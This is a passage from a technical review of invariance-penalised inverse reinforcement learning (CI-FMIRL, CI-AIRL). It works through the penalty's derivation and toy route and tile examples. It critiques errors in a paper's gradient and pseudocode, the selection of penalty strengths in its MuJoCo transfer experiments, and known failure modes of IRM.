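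The assumption works if "optimal" means good for the shared task, not what a particular expert would choose. If a courier picks the river path from several equally fast routes, that changes which states appear in the recordings, but every recorded step is still optimal for the delivery. This is no longer true if the courier takes a slower route to enjoy the river. The method therefore suits preferences that don't make the expert worse at the task.

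### The penalty as a gap between averages

Let φ(ζ) be the total reward that a network gives to path ζ, and let w be a multiplier fixed at 1, as in IRMv1. The maximum-entropy model is then

P(ζ) = exp(w·φ(ζ)) / Z(w),

and the log-probability of one demonstration is w·φ(ζ) − log Z(w). The penalty needs the slope of this expression with respect to w. The slope of w·φ(ζ) is φ(ζ). Since Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·φ) over all paths, its slope is the sum of φ·exp(w·φ), and dividing by Z(w) gives the slope of log Z(w), which is the average of φ under the model. Averaging over the demonstrations in setting e gives

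slope in e = average φ in e's demonstrations − average φ under the model.

The penalty for the setting is the square of this gap. If φ is a list of features and w is a list of weights, the penalty is the sum of the squared gaps for all the features. This is Proposition 1 of Ovinnikov and colleagues.

Ziebart and colleagues use the same difference to train their weights, but compute it over all the demonstrations together. Ordinary training stops when this pooled difference is zero, whereas the penalty is zero only if the difference is zero in every setting.

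When all the settings have the same dynamics and starting states, the model's average for a feature is the same in every setting. Each setting's expert average has to equal the model's, so the expert averages also have to equal one another. A feature that records which route an expert took fails this test if each group has its own route, while one that records whether the expert reached the corner passes if every group and the model always get there.

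If the dynamics differ between settings, the model's average must be computed separately for each one. An expert on a waxed floor may slip and earn less reward on average than an expert on a dry floor, although both want the same thing. Comparing both with a single model average would penalise the correct reward. Ovinnikov and colleagues allow settings to differ in dynamics and starting states, but their formula contains only one model average, so it fits only settings that differ in preferences.

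Requiring equal averages is also stricter than requiring an unchanging probability of being optimal. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that methods which match feature distributions across settings can enforce the wrong invariance, because a true cause may be more common in one setting than another. Suppose a careful group of experts takes the muddy route on 10% of its trips and a careless group takes it on 30%. Both groups dislike mud, but no single model average can match both 10% and 30%. If mud is the only feature, the penalty reaches zero only when mud's weight is zero.

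The full objective is to

minimise Σₑ [ −(average log-probability of e's demonstrations) + λ · (gap in e)² ].

As printed, Ovinnikov and colleagues' objective maximises the log-probability *plus* λ times the squared gap, which would favour rewards on which the groups disagree. But their text describes the term as a penalty on violations, so they surely intended the objective above.

### The penalty on the three routes

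In the three-route example, the pooled data contained 40 demonstrations of route A, 10 of route B and 1 of route C, and ordinary training gave the routes rewards of 0, −1.39 and −3.69. Now let each route's group be a setting. Under the pooled model, the average reward is

0.784 × 0 + 0.196 × (−1.39) + 0.020 × (−3.69) ≈ −0.34.

Each group always takes its own route, so its average is that route's reward:

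| Group | Group's average reward | Model's average reward | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.34 | 0.12 |
| B | −1.39 | −0.34 | 1.09 |
| C | −3.69 | −0.34 | 11.19 |

The penalties add up to about 12.4, and nearly all of that comes from the group with a single demonstration. Group A always takes the route with the highest reward, so scaling the rewards up would fit its behaviour better. Scaling them down would better fit the behaviour of Groups B and C.

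Ordinary training had already brought the pooled gap to zero, so the three gaps cancel exactly when weighted by the number of runs. A penalty computed on the mixed data would therefore also be zero. In this example, then, IRMv1 needs the settings to be specified explicitly, although Ovinnikov and Buhmann remark in their earlier paper on imitation learning that it does not.

If all three routes have a reward of 0, every group's average reward equals the model's, and the penalty is zero. Suppose there is also a dead-end path that nobody demonstrates, with a reward of −10. The model takes it about once in 66,000 runs, which shifts its average reward by 0.00015, so the penalty is still practically zero.

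Raising the dead end's reward to 0 as well makes the penalty exactly zero. Every path then gets the same reward, so the reward is useless for the task, like the rule in the regression example that always predicts 0.

Only the likelihood term keeps the dead end's reward low. When all four paths have the same reward, the model gives each demonstration a probability of one quarter. Lowering the dead end's reward to −10 raises that probability to almost one third, so the loss for each setting falls from 1.39 to 1.10. The full objective is therefore lower for the useful reward than for the constant one at any value of λ.

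However, gradient descent may not find it. Between the two solutions, the dead end has a moderately low reward, the model still takes it fairly often, and the groups' averages differ slightly from the model's, which raises the penalty. If training starts with all four rewards equal and λ is above about 10, this increase stops the dead end's reward from falling far. At λ = 100, that reward settles only 0.02 below the others. These values are specific to this example, but training can get stuck near a constant reward in the same way elsewhere.

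### Would equal weights be enough?

The maximum-entropy model can also give all three routes the same reward without any penalty. This happens if each group counts equally, regardless of its number of runs, because every route then has a share of one third.

The objective above weights each setting equally because it averages within settings before adding them together. It would still equalise the routes at λ = 0. Ovinnikov and colleagues also give an earlier, constrained version of the problem that sums over individual demonstrations, so a setting with 40 demonstrations counts 40 times as much as a setting with one. Moving from the constrained version to the objective above therefore both changes the weights and adds the penalty.

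The natural control is an unregularised baseline that weights the groups equally, but the paper doesn't report one. Without it, an improvement over pooling in an unbalanced dataset could come from the equal weighting, the penalty or both. Arjovsky and colleagues do weight the settings equally when they define the unregularised baseline for IRM.

Adding the penalty to the ordinary pooled loss instead brings the routes closer together but never makes them exactly equal. With the pooled loss averaged over the 51 runs and λ = 10, the difference between routes A and C falls from 3.69 to about 0.04.

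The penalty can still help where equal weights don't. Suppose two of three groups prefer route A and the third prefers route B. With equal weights, route A has two thirds of the data, and its reward is higher by ln 2 (0.69). The three squared gaps add up to 0.32, so the penalty pushes the two rewards closer together. Equal weights made the rewards of the original three routes equal only because exactly one group preferred each route.

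Ovinnikov and colleagues describe a second grid, with five groups of 50 trajectories each. Because the groups are the same size, pooling the trajectories is equivalent to weighting the groups equally, so this grid is a better test of the penalty itself.

### The algorithm for small state spaces

CI-FMIRL (causal-invariance-regularised feature matching IRL) is for environments small enough to compute how often the model visits every state. It builds on *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015), which uses a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features to give each state a reward. A planning step works out the model's policy from these rewards, and a forward pass computes how often that policy visits each state. Training then raises or lowers each state's reward according to the difference between the expert's visits and the model's.

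The maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues is the special case in which the network has a single linear layer. With more layers, the reward can depend on combinations of features, and the network can also learn which features to use. The invariance penalty is meant to influence that choice.

CI-FMIRL works as follows:

1. Take the demonstrations with their setting labels, and initialise the reward and the feature network.
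2. For setting e, compute the experts' average features and subtract the model's average features.
3. Compute how the penalty changes with the features, combine this with the likelihood gradient using the weight λ, and pass the result back through the network.
4. Use value iteration, which works out how much reward can follow from each state, to compute the policy for the new reward.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the reward stops changing, then return it.

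The printed pseudocode puts this whole loop inside another loop over the settings. Followed literally, it would train the network to convergence on group A, then group B, then group C, and group C's single run could overwrite what the network had learned from the other 50. But the objective requires summing the gradients from all the settings before each update.

### A mistake in the penalty's gradient

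Step 3 requires the gradient of the penalty with respect to the features, and the paper's appendix derives it incorrectly. Let c(s) be how much more often a setting's experts visit state s than the model does. If φ(s) is the reward in state s, the gap is the sum of c(s)·φ(s) over all states. Wulfmeier and colleagues show that c(s) is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward in state s.

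Ovinnikov and colleagues replace this difference in visits with the gap in average features, and state that this gap doesn't depend on the features φ. But both quantities depend on φ. Changing φ changes the reward, which changes the model's policy and so its visits. The feature gap also contains φ directly.

Even if the visits were fixed, the appendix would have the wrong formula. The gradient for state s would be

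2 · gap · c(s),

but the appendix gives 2‖c‖²φ(s), where ‖c‖² is the sum of the squared differences in visits. The table shows how much this matters for the pooled rewards in the three-route example, treating each route as one state. A positive gradient means that training lowers the reward, and a negative one means that training raises it.

| Route | Correct gradient | Gradient with the model's visits held fixed | Appendix formula |
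|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.2 | 7.0 | 0 |
| B | −2.2 | −0.5 | −8.2 |
| C | −7.1 | −6.5 | −21.9 |

Holding the visits fixed gives the right directions here, though it greatly underestimates the change for route B. The appendix formula instead pulls every reward towards zero, much as weight decay does, and pulls harder when the visits differ more. Unlike the true penalty, it also changes if we add 5 to every reward.

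The appendix formula's largest error is in the gradient for the dead end. When the three routes have rewards of 0 and the dead end has −10, the correct gradient is almost zero. The appendix formula gives −40, so training would raise the reward of a path that nobody should take. Software that differentiates the penalty automatically would avoid this error. If the program for the grid experiments used the appendix formula, those experiments partly tested a form of weight decay.

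### The adversarial version

For larger state spaces, Ovinnikov and colleagues use an expression for Z(w) that avoids the sum over all paths. The value of log Z is the highest average reward plus entropy that any distribution over paths can achieve. A policy trained to maximise reward plus entropy can therefore take the model's place, and the gap becomes

average φ in e's demonstrations − average φ in the policy's runs.

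Proposition 2 shows that this equals the gap in Proposition 1 when the policy and the model have the same distribution over paths, which they usually don't during training. A robot that still falls over will have a large gap with every group of experts, even if the groups agree perfectly with one another, so early in training the penalty partly measures the policy's lack of skill.

The practical algorithm, CI-AIRL, applies the penalty to a discriminator:

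1. Initialise the policy, a critic that estimates future reward, and the discriminator.
2. For setting e, run the current policy and store its transitions.
3. Train the discriminator to tell that setting's expert transitions from the policy's, with λ times the squared slope added to the classification loss.
4. Train the policy and critic on the reward from the discriminator, using soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that reuses stored experience.
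5. Move to the next setting, and finally return the reward and the policy.

The pseudocode goes through the settings only once, but a working program would need to repeat the loop many times. It also maximises the classification loss plus the penalty, when the discriminator should minimise both. CI-AIRL, too, weights the groups equally whatever their size, because each setting gets one turn per round.

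Ovinnikov and Buhmann had already applied this penalty to a discriminator in 2023, and they allowed settings to come from a second source. Soft actor-critic stores transitions from the learner's earlier policies, and they treated these transitions as coming from different settings. But earlier policies differ in skill as well as habit, so this doesn't fit the later assumption that every setting contains near-optimal behaviour.

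The Lipschitz penalty, the main alternative in their later experiments, also penalises a slope. It limits how steeply the discriminator's output changes with its input, without distinguishing between settings. The invariance penalty instead penalises how steeply each setting's loss changes with the multiplier w.

For a discriminator, the loss and its slope differ from those in Proposition 1. Let h(s, a) be the discriminator's raw score, which it converts into a probability D = 1 / (1 + exp(−h)) that the transition came from an expert. If w multiplies h, the slope in setting e is

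average of D·h over the policy's transitions − average of (1 − D)·h over e's transitions.

This slope is zero whenever h is zero everywhere, which happens when the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every transition. Ordinary adversarial training also ends in this state once the policy matches the pooled experts. In the three-route example, the policy would then take route A 78% of the time, and the penalty would be zero in all three settings. The penalty could affect how training reaches this unequal solution, but it would not rule it out.

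In the AIRL discriminator of Fu and colleagues, h equals f(s, a) − log π(a | s), and multiplying only the learned score f by w avoids this problem. The slope at D = 0.5 is then half the difference between the policy's average f and the experts' average f in that setting. This difference is the gap from Proposition 1, so groups with different averages would still incur a penalty. The pseudocode of Ovinnikov and colleagues describes the multiplier only as a fixed scalar predictor, so either placement is possible. GAIL has no separate f, so its penalty always vanishes when the discriminator can no longer tell the policy from the experts.

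## Does the penalty make learned rewards transfer better in experiments?

Ovinnikov and colleagues tested the penalty on two small grids, five simulated robots and a simulated lunar lander. In the robot tests, policies trained on rewards learned with the invariance penalty had the highest average score in 55 of 60 comparisons. It is much less clear that the penalty achieved this by removing spurious features, because each robot's demonstrations all came from one policy with random noise added, and the researchers chose the penalty's strength based on which values performed best.

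### The grids

The three-route example, with its three groups of very unequal size, comes from the first grid. Ovinnikov and colleagues learned rewards with no penalty, with a penalty on large weights, and with the invariance penalty at λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.05, then plotted each reward as a map of the grid. The rewards learned without the invariance penalty fit the recorded routes too closely. Those learned with it reflected all three routes, especially at λ = 0.05.

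Equal weighting could explain the difference from the unregularised baseline. The improvement between λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.05 is better evidence that the penalty itself helps, because the weighting was presumably the same in both runs.

In the second grid, five groups of equal size all travel horizontally towards a goal on the right, so weighting can't explain any difference. The unregularised reward again followed the recorded paths. A Lipschitz penalty gave a simpler map, but the reward didn't rise towards the goal. With the invariance penalty, the reward rose towards the goal at both λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5.

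These results are encouraging, but they come from judging pictures of the learned rewards by eye. Ovinnikov and colleagues write that the penalised reward would be easier to use if someone added obstacles to the first grid, but they don't report testing this. They could have added a wall, used value iteration to compute the best policy for each reward, and scored each policy by the true reward. Value iteration is quick on a grid this size, and the test would have shown whether the better-looking reward also transfers better.

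### The robots

The robot experiments do measure transfer. They use five standard tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which a robot has to move forward: Ant (four legs), Walker2d (two legs), Hopper (one leg), HalfCheetah and Humanoid. For each robot, the procedure was as follows:

1. Take a policy that someone else has already trained on the true reward, and record ten demonstrations. At each time step, add Gaussian noise to the action with probability 0.3, to make the demonstrations more varied.
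2. Learn a reward from them with one of three adversarial methods: AIRL, GAIL or MEIRL, which adapts maximum-entropy IRL to large state spaces.
3. Change the robot's body masses, joint ranges or motor ranges, or the friction of the ground, by adding random noise of magnitude 0.2.
4. Train a new policy from scratch on the learned reward for a million steps, and score it by the true reward.

The table gives the results for AIRL with changed body masses. The scores are averages over ten runs of the trained policy, and each ± is the reported spread. The experiment used five random seeds.

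| Robot | Unregularised | Lipschitz penalty | Invariance penalty | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 ± 1,049 | 1,194 ± 1,583 | 1,880 ± 935 | 3,168 ± 1,716 |
| Walker2d | −3 ± 1 | 3,388 ± 1,586 | 4,163 ± 517 | 3,565 ± 527 |
| Hopper | 78 ± 88 | 3,383 ± 234 | 3,335 ± 222 | 3,120 ± 524 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 ± 461 | 4,389 ± 727 | 4,478 ± 533 | 4,341 ± 2,020 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 ± 1,759 | 1,789 ± 1,643 | 5,108 ± 119 | 4,774 ± 2,064 |

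The invariance penalty has the highest average on every robot except Hopper, but the Lipschitz penalty does nearly as well on most of them. It achieves 96% of the invariance penalty's improvement over the baseline on HalfCheetah, 81% on Walker2d, 47% on Ant and slightly over 100% on Hopper. The Lipschitz penalty doesn't use the settings, so most of the improvement on three of the five robots can be achieved without invariance. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also improved AIRL's transfer with a different regulariser that isn't based on invariance.

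Humanoid is the exception, where the Lipschitz penalty made the reward much worse. But the unregularised reward already worked well there, and the invariance penalty's 656-point lead over this baseline is smaller than the baseline's spread. If the spreads are standard deviations over five seeds, the invariance penalty doesn't beat both alternatives by two standard errors on any robot in this table.

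The expert's scores are the same in all the tables, whichever physical property changed, so they don't measure how well a policy trained on the true reward would do on each altered robot. Fu and colleagues reported that score for their disabled ant. Without a comparable score in these tables, Ant's 1,880 is hard to interpret.

### Other methods and other changes

The results for the other reward-learning methods favour the invariance penalty more strongly. These are some of the largest gains and clearest losses:

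| Method, robot and change | Unregularised | Lipschitz penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, Walker2d, joint range | 359 ± 255 | 577 ± 551 | 3,480 ± 1,242 |
| MEIRL, Hopper, body mass | 3 ± 0.2 | 1,045 ± 55 | 2,351 ± 679 |
| AIRL, Humanoid, motor range | 357 ± 136 | 312 ± 90 | 2,731 ± 982 |
| GAIL, HalfCheetah, friction | 1,563 ± 1,246 | 4,796 ± 1,019 | 4,037 ± 983 |
| MEIRL, Ant, joint range | −57 ± 93 | −554 ± 82 | −337 ± 1,311 |

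Rewards learned with the invariance penalty ranked first in all but five cases: AIRL on Hopper with changed mass or friction, GAIL on HalfCheetah with changed friction, and MEIRL on Ant with changed joint range or friction. In the two MEIRL cases, the ant did not learn to walk with any of the rewards.

By the same two-standard-error test, the invariance penalty beats both alternatives in 19 of the 60 comparisons. It does so in ten of MEIRL's 20 comparisons, seven of GAIL's and only two of AIRL's. The clearest gains therefore come mostly from methods whose unregularised rewards were of little use. For GAIL, this is unsurprising, because Fu and colleagues had already argued that its reward can't be re-optimised when the environment changes.

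Ovinnikov and colleagues also varied how much the robots' body mass changed. With AIRL, the invariance penalty improved scores over a wide range of mass changes on three of the five robots and did not lower them on the other two.

In the LunarLander test, a spacecraft must land under changed gravity, wind or turbulence. The demonstrations again came from one trained policy with added noise, and the reward came from AIRL. With the invariance penalty at λ = 100, new policies learned faster and reached considerably higher scores than with the Lipschitz penalty or no penalty. This extends the result beyond walking robots, though the paper gives only learning curves.

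### Choosing the strength after seeing the results

Ovinnikov and colleagues tried four nonzero values of λ, from 0.1 to 100, and two nonzero strengths of the Lipschitz penalty. They report the best-performing values for each robot. This makes it more likely that the invariance penalty does well by luck.

They describe testing "combinations" of the two penalties' strengths. If they tested every combination, there were 15 versions of each reward: one without a penalty, two with only the Lipschitz penalty and 12 with the invariance penalty, of which eight also had the Lipschitz penalty. If neither penalty had any effect and the scores differed only by chance, one of those 12 would still come first 80% of the time, or in 48 of 60 comparisons. If they never used the two penalties together, the figure would be four in seven, or about 34 of 60. The actual number, 55, is higher than either, but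 it is much weaker evidence than it would be if each method had had an equal chance of winning. The comparisons are also not independent, because a reward learned once on the original robot can be tested under all four changes.

Luck can also inflate the gains. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1,000 points, an average over five seeds typically varies by about 450. The best of 12 such averages will be about 730 points too high on average, and the best of two about 250 too high. The invariance penalty would then appear to lead by about 480 points even if it had no effect. In the table for changed body masses, it led the Lipschitz penalty by 774 points on Walker2d and 686 on Ant. Picking the best averages could therefore account for much of those leads, but not for differences of several thousand points.

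The paper doesn't list the penalty strengths behind each number in its tables, so it's unclear whether any of the reported runs used both penalties. If some did, the comparison would be between the Lipschitz penalty alone and the Lipschitz penalty plus the invariance penalty, and the near-ties on Hopper and HalfCheetah would be unsurprising.

Choosing λ by the true reward is also impossible in real use, because the true reward is unknown. Ovinnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the best λ depends strongly on the data and the environment, and they say the method's main limitation is that it has no automatic way to set λ.

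### One expert counted as several

In the robot experiments, the same policy produced all ten demonstrations on the same robot, with noise from the same distribution, so they differ only by chance and contain no habits specific to one expert. Ovinnikov and colleagues don't explain how they divided these demonstrations into settings. In their notation, each trajectory comes from a separate expert, so they probably used ten settings with one demonstration each.

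If so, the theory of invariance gives no reason to expect an improvement, because a spurious feature would have the same relation to expert behaviour in every setting, apart from random variation. Yoshida and Slavakis conclude that IRMv1 gives little protection when the training settings are very similar and spurious features are enough for a low loss.

The penalty could still act as a general guard against fitting the details of single demonstrations, which may well be useful when there are only ten. Suppose that, in the maximum-entropy version, a learned reward gives two demonstrations totals of 9 and 11, and the model's average is 10. The pooled gap is zero. If each demonstration is treated as its own setting, the gaps are −1 and +1, and their squares add up to a penalty of 2. Training can reduce this penalty by giving both demonstrations the same total.

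The penalty may also work against the true reward. The expert's score on Ant was 3,168 ± 1,716, so some runs were far better than others. The true reward would give these runs very different totals, so it would incur a large penalty. This variation between runs breaks the assumption that every setting contains near-optimal behaviour.

All the demonstrations also came from a single set of dynamics, so the experiments don't show that the penalty resolves the ambiguity caused by potential shaping.

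None of the robot experiments contained a known spurious feature either. A direct test would give each group of experts a different irrelevant habit, check that the unregularised reward depends on these habits, and see whether the penalty removes the dependence. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* builds tasks with a known spurious feature for another method, using cubes that differ in size and colour when only size matters.

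### Transfer or retraining?

The scores of the unregularised AIRL rewards suggest another explanation for the gains. On Walker2d, these rewards produced scores between −4 and 0 whether the change was to mass, joints, motors or friction, and on Hopper they produced scores between 38 and 149. It would be surprising if four different moderate changes each ruined a good reward so completely. A simpler explanation is that the rewards could not train a new policy even on the original robot, as happened when Gleave and colleagues retrained policies on AIRL's reward in its original maze.

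Retraining on the unaltered robot as well would check this, but the tables don't include such a test. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) ran one and found that its own method's rewards could train new policies to expert level in the original environments, except on Hopper. If the unregularised AIRL rewards fail this test and the penalised ones pass, the invariance penalty would still be valuable, but for making rewards usable for training new policies rather than robust to new dynamics.

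Ovinnikov and colleagues report that the penalty had no significant effect on the policies trained alongside the reward on the original robots. This is consistent with their account, since an invariance method should help mainly when something changes. But the transfer tests differed in two ways: the robot's physics had changed, and the policies were trained from scratch on a finished reward. Either difference could explain why the penalty mattered only in the transfer tests.

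AIRL's results also vary a lot between training runs. Gleave and colleagues trained it five times and kept the run with the highest true score, which they note biased their results in AIRL's favour. Ovinnikov and colleagues don't specify whether they used their five seeds to learn five rewards or to train five policies on one reward. If they used one reward, the reported spreads leave out a major source of variation. AIRL was also unreliable in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where a version that reuses stored experience failed to retrain a policy on an ant with altered legs.

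### The 2023 workshop paper

Ovinnikov and Buhmann tested the penalty a year earlier as a way to improve imitation. They scored only the policy trained alongside the discriminator, and only in the original environment, so these experiments don't measure reward transfer. However, one of them used experts with different habits, which the robot experiments lack.

In that experiment, an agent moves across a plane to a target, and the true reward depends on its distance from the target. Ten demonstrations pass through an intermediate goal that varies between experts. A good reward should ignore these detours. Ovinnikov and Buhmann tried four values of λ, from 0.01 to 10, with GAIL and AIRL, and updated the discriminator 1, 2, 5 or 10 times per round. The penalty did better than the unregularised baseline in exactly 16 of the 32 comparisons in their table, which doesn't support their description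 of its effect as consistently positive.

The penalty looks better if we pick the best λ in each of the eight rows. It then beats the baseline in seven, though in one of those by only 45 points, when the spreads are in the thousands. But even if the penalty had no effect, the best of four values of λ would beat a single baseline in an average of 6.4 rows out of eight. So the experiment best suited to showing a benefit from invariance shows no clear sign of one.

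The results on four MuJoCo robots were much stronger. Ovinnikov and Buhmann used GAIL and AIRL, each with two reinforcement learning methods: soft actor-critic and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from fresh runs. They set both the invariance penalty and a rival gradient penalty to a strength of 50. The invariance penalty beat the unregularised baseline in all 16 cases and the gradient penalty in 15. With AIRL and soft actor-critic, it raised Walker2d's score from 2,356 ± 646 to 4,213 ± 59. The exception was HalfCheetah with GAIL and PPO, where the gradient penalty scored 4,118 and the invariance penalty 2,788. Using one fixed strength avoids the selection problem of the later tables, unless they chose 50 through a search. Some of the wins mean little, because the robot still performed far worse than the expert. With GAIL and PPO, Ant's score rose from 18 to 26, while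 the expert scored 4,304.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann saw the large gains with soft actor-critic as support for treating its stored transitions as different settings. This evidence is thin, because the gain in points was larger with soft actor-critic in only five of the eight comparisons and larger with PPO in the other three.

These gains are also hard to reconcile with the 2024 finding that the penalty has no significant effect on policies trained alongside the reward. The two papers used different penalty strengths and different demonstrations (the HalfCheetah expert averaged 9,019 in 2023 and 4,341 in 2024). Either difference might explain the conflict, but neither paper tests this, and the 2024 paper doesn't discuss it.

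### Replications and later comparisons

As of December 2026, no other research group appears to have replicated either paper or published a comparison, and code for the penalty does not appear to be public. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) had investigated adding an invariant-risk term to an imitation loss, but its aim was to learn a policy that generalises, not a reward.

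Work on transferable rewards has continued without the penalty. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) test rewards on MuJoCo robots in new combinations of dynamics and goals. Their review of related methods covers several that look for features shared across tasks or environments, but doesn't mention the invariance penalty. Their demonstrations come from several labelled combinations of dynamics and goals, the kind of data the penalty's robot experiments lacked.

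## When does invariance fail to remove a spurious feature?

An invariance penalty can detect a spurious feature only if the feature's relation to good behaviour differs between settings. Even then, IRM sometimes keeps the feature. Research in 2020 and 2021 explained most of the reasons, but it studied classifiers rather than rewards. Tests from 2026 show that IRM can work well when the settings expose a known spurious feature. Learning rewards carries a further danger, because experts may also differ on things that matter.

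### Too few settings

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a classifier that predicts a label of +1 or −1. Some features have the same relation to the label in every setting, but for spurious features the relation varies. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so any failure comes from IRM itself rather than from limited samples.

Suppose two spurious features, A and B, each have noise of variance 1. In the first setting, A equals the label on average and B equals half the label. The second setting swaps them. Neither feature satisfies IRM's constraint alone, because the best coefficient on A is 2 in the first setting and 1 in the second. But the sum A + B averages 1.5 times the label in both settings, with the same noise variance, so its best coefficient is 1.5 in both and its IRM penalty is zero.

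A classifier that uses only A + B is right 86% of the time, compared with 69% for one that uses only the one invariant feature, if that feature averages 0.5 times the label. IRM therefore selects a classifier that includes A + B. In a new setting where A and B both reverse, a classifier that uses only A + B would be right only 14% of the time. V-REx has the same problem because A + B gives equal losses in the two training settings.

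A third setting in which A and B both average 1 would rule out the sum, because its best coefficient there is 2. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear features and apart from special coincidences, IRM's best solution ignores the spurious features if and only if there are more settings than spurious features. By this count, a linear reward would need at least 16 settings if 15 of the 19 numbers that describe the mug robot's state were spurious, and a reward computed from a camera image could need thousands.

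For nonlinear features, no such count guarantees success. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only the invariant features in a region near the training data and all the features elsewhere. With 100 spurious features, this region can exclude fewer than four training examples in a million, so the penalty is tiny. Data from a sufficiently different setting falls almost entirely outside the region, where the classifier behaves like the unregularised baseline.

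The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training would find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that the proof also relies on settings that barely overlap, because the classifier has to recognise which examples resemble the training data. The construction is still worrying for learned rewards, since a policy trained under new dynamics is likely to visit states far from the demonstrations.

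### When one multiplier checks too little

IRMv1 checks only whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss. Kamath and colleagues show how much this can miss with a simplified version of the coloured digits. Shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training settings, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. In the test, colour agrees only 10% of the time. The table gives half the mean squared error:

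| Method | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 75% | Colour agrees 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, infinitely strong penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Exact IRM uses only shape and predicts +0.8 or −0.8. IRMv1 also follows shape, but its prediction has size 0.96 when colour agrees with shape and 0.29 when it doesn't. In the 80% setting, the best sizes would be about 0.95 and 0.38, so IRMv1's predictions are slightly too large when colour and shape agree and too small when they disagree. A larger multiplier would increase the first error and reduce the second. These effects cancel exactly, so the penalty is zero.

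The penalty for this rule is zero however often colour agrees with the label. More settings help only if they bring colour's average agreement with the label to between about 29% and 71%, where colour carries little information. Raising λ makes the rule depend *more* on colour. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these percentages, IRMv1 did about as well as the unregularised baseline. On the original coloured digits, it did much better than the baseline.

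Pooling, exact IRM and IRMv1 give the same yes-or-no answers in this example, so they have the same accuracy. For a reward, though, the size of the score matters, because optimizing a policy involves trading one reward off against another.

Small samples cause a separate problem. Kamath and colleagues took three settings where an infinitely strong penalty finds the right rule, then changed the percentages by at most half a point to imitate sampling error. After that change, the same method always predicted 0. A reward learned this way would be constant. The robot experiments probably used one demonstration per setting, in which case their sampling errors were far larger than half a point.

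### Choosing the penalty's strength

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared fourteen methods on seven image datasets and trained 58,000 networks. When they tuned every method with equal care, none beat the unregularised baseline's average accuracy by more than one point. An earlier version, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), gives IRM an average of 66.0% and the baseline 67.0%. Its results on coloured digits show why tuning matters:

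| Data used to choose λ and other training options | Unregularised baseline | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples from the training settings | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training setting held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test setting | 58.5% | 70.2% |

These figures are averages over different choices of test setting. IRM had a clear advantage only when the researchers tuned it on data like the test data, which it was supposed to handle without having seen. Tuning on held-back examples from the training settings favours a weak penalty, because a network that uses colour does better on those examples. The same problem arises for a learned reward, because the penalty weight λ that gives the best predictions of the demonstrations may be too small to remove the experts' habits.

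The benchmark is weaker evidence about whether the penalty works once λ is right. In the six other datasets, the settings differ mainly in how the images look, such as their rotation, and probably not in how the images relate to their labels, so IRM has little to remove. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) also attributes the benchmark result to small batches. The original IRM experiments computed the penalty on batches of 25,000 examples, while the benchmark used fewer than 512, and the smaller batches make an invariant relation much harder to learn.

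### Recent tests where IRM works

In 2026, Grunenwald and colleagues found much larger benefits with text classifiers. They combined three datasets with three ways of creating a spurious correlation, then reversed the correlation in the test data. IRMv1 beat the unregularised baseline in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower.

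Another experiment used a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in short biographies. The classifier had to tell two professions apart. The person's gender matched the profession's usual gender 99% of the time in one training setting, 80% in the other, and never in the test. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, IRMv1 raised test accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, it raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still no better than guessing.

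These results are consistent with the count from Rosenfeld and colleagues. Each test had essentially one spurious feature, so two settings could be enough. The researchers also knew the feature in advance and chose settings that exposed it. In earlier work that Grunenwald and colleagues review, IRM helped little when the settings were ordinary genres of text, and more when researchers built the settings around a known bias. IRM therefore seems most reliable when we already know which feature to remove.

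### Habits that cancel or never vary

The same shortage of settings can occur in reward learning. Suppose one group of experts usually crosses three red tiles and one blue tile per trip, and another group of the same size usually crosses one red and three blue. Colour is irrelevant to the task, and a route chosen without regard to colour would cross one tile of each.

Ordinary maximum-entropy training raises the reward for both colours until the model crosses two tiles of each. If the layout is symmetric in the two colours, every coloured tile gets the same reward, c. Both groups and the model then collect 4c per trip from coloured tiles. With a single multiplier, the penalty is therefore zero in both settings, even though the reward encourages the robot to cross coloured tiles. A third group that crossed three tiles of each colour would reveal the mistake.

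No choice of groups helps if a spurious relation never varies. If nobody had recorded the spoon behind the patient's head in the Feeding task, the correct reward for position, −|x|, and the mistaken one, −x, would be equal in every recorded state. Since that reward was learned from comparisons of recorded trajectories, both versions would have the same loss and penalty however we divided the data. In IRL, the learner's own runs might move the spoon too far and reveal the error, but the ordinary loss would detect it without an invariance penalty.

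### The safety margin

Experts can also differ in ways that matter to the task. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two equally long routes, one along the edge of a staircase and one at a safe distance from it. A careful group of experts takes the safer route on 95% of trips. Another group of the same size takes it on 55% of trips and never falls, because the floor is dry.

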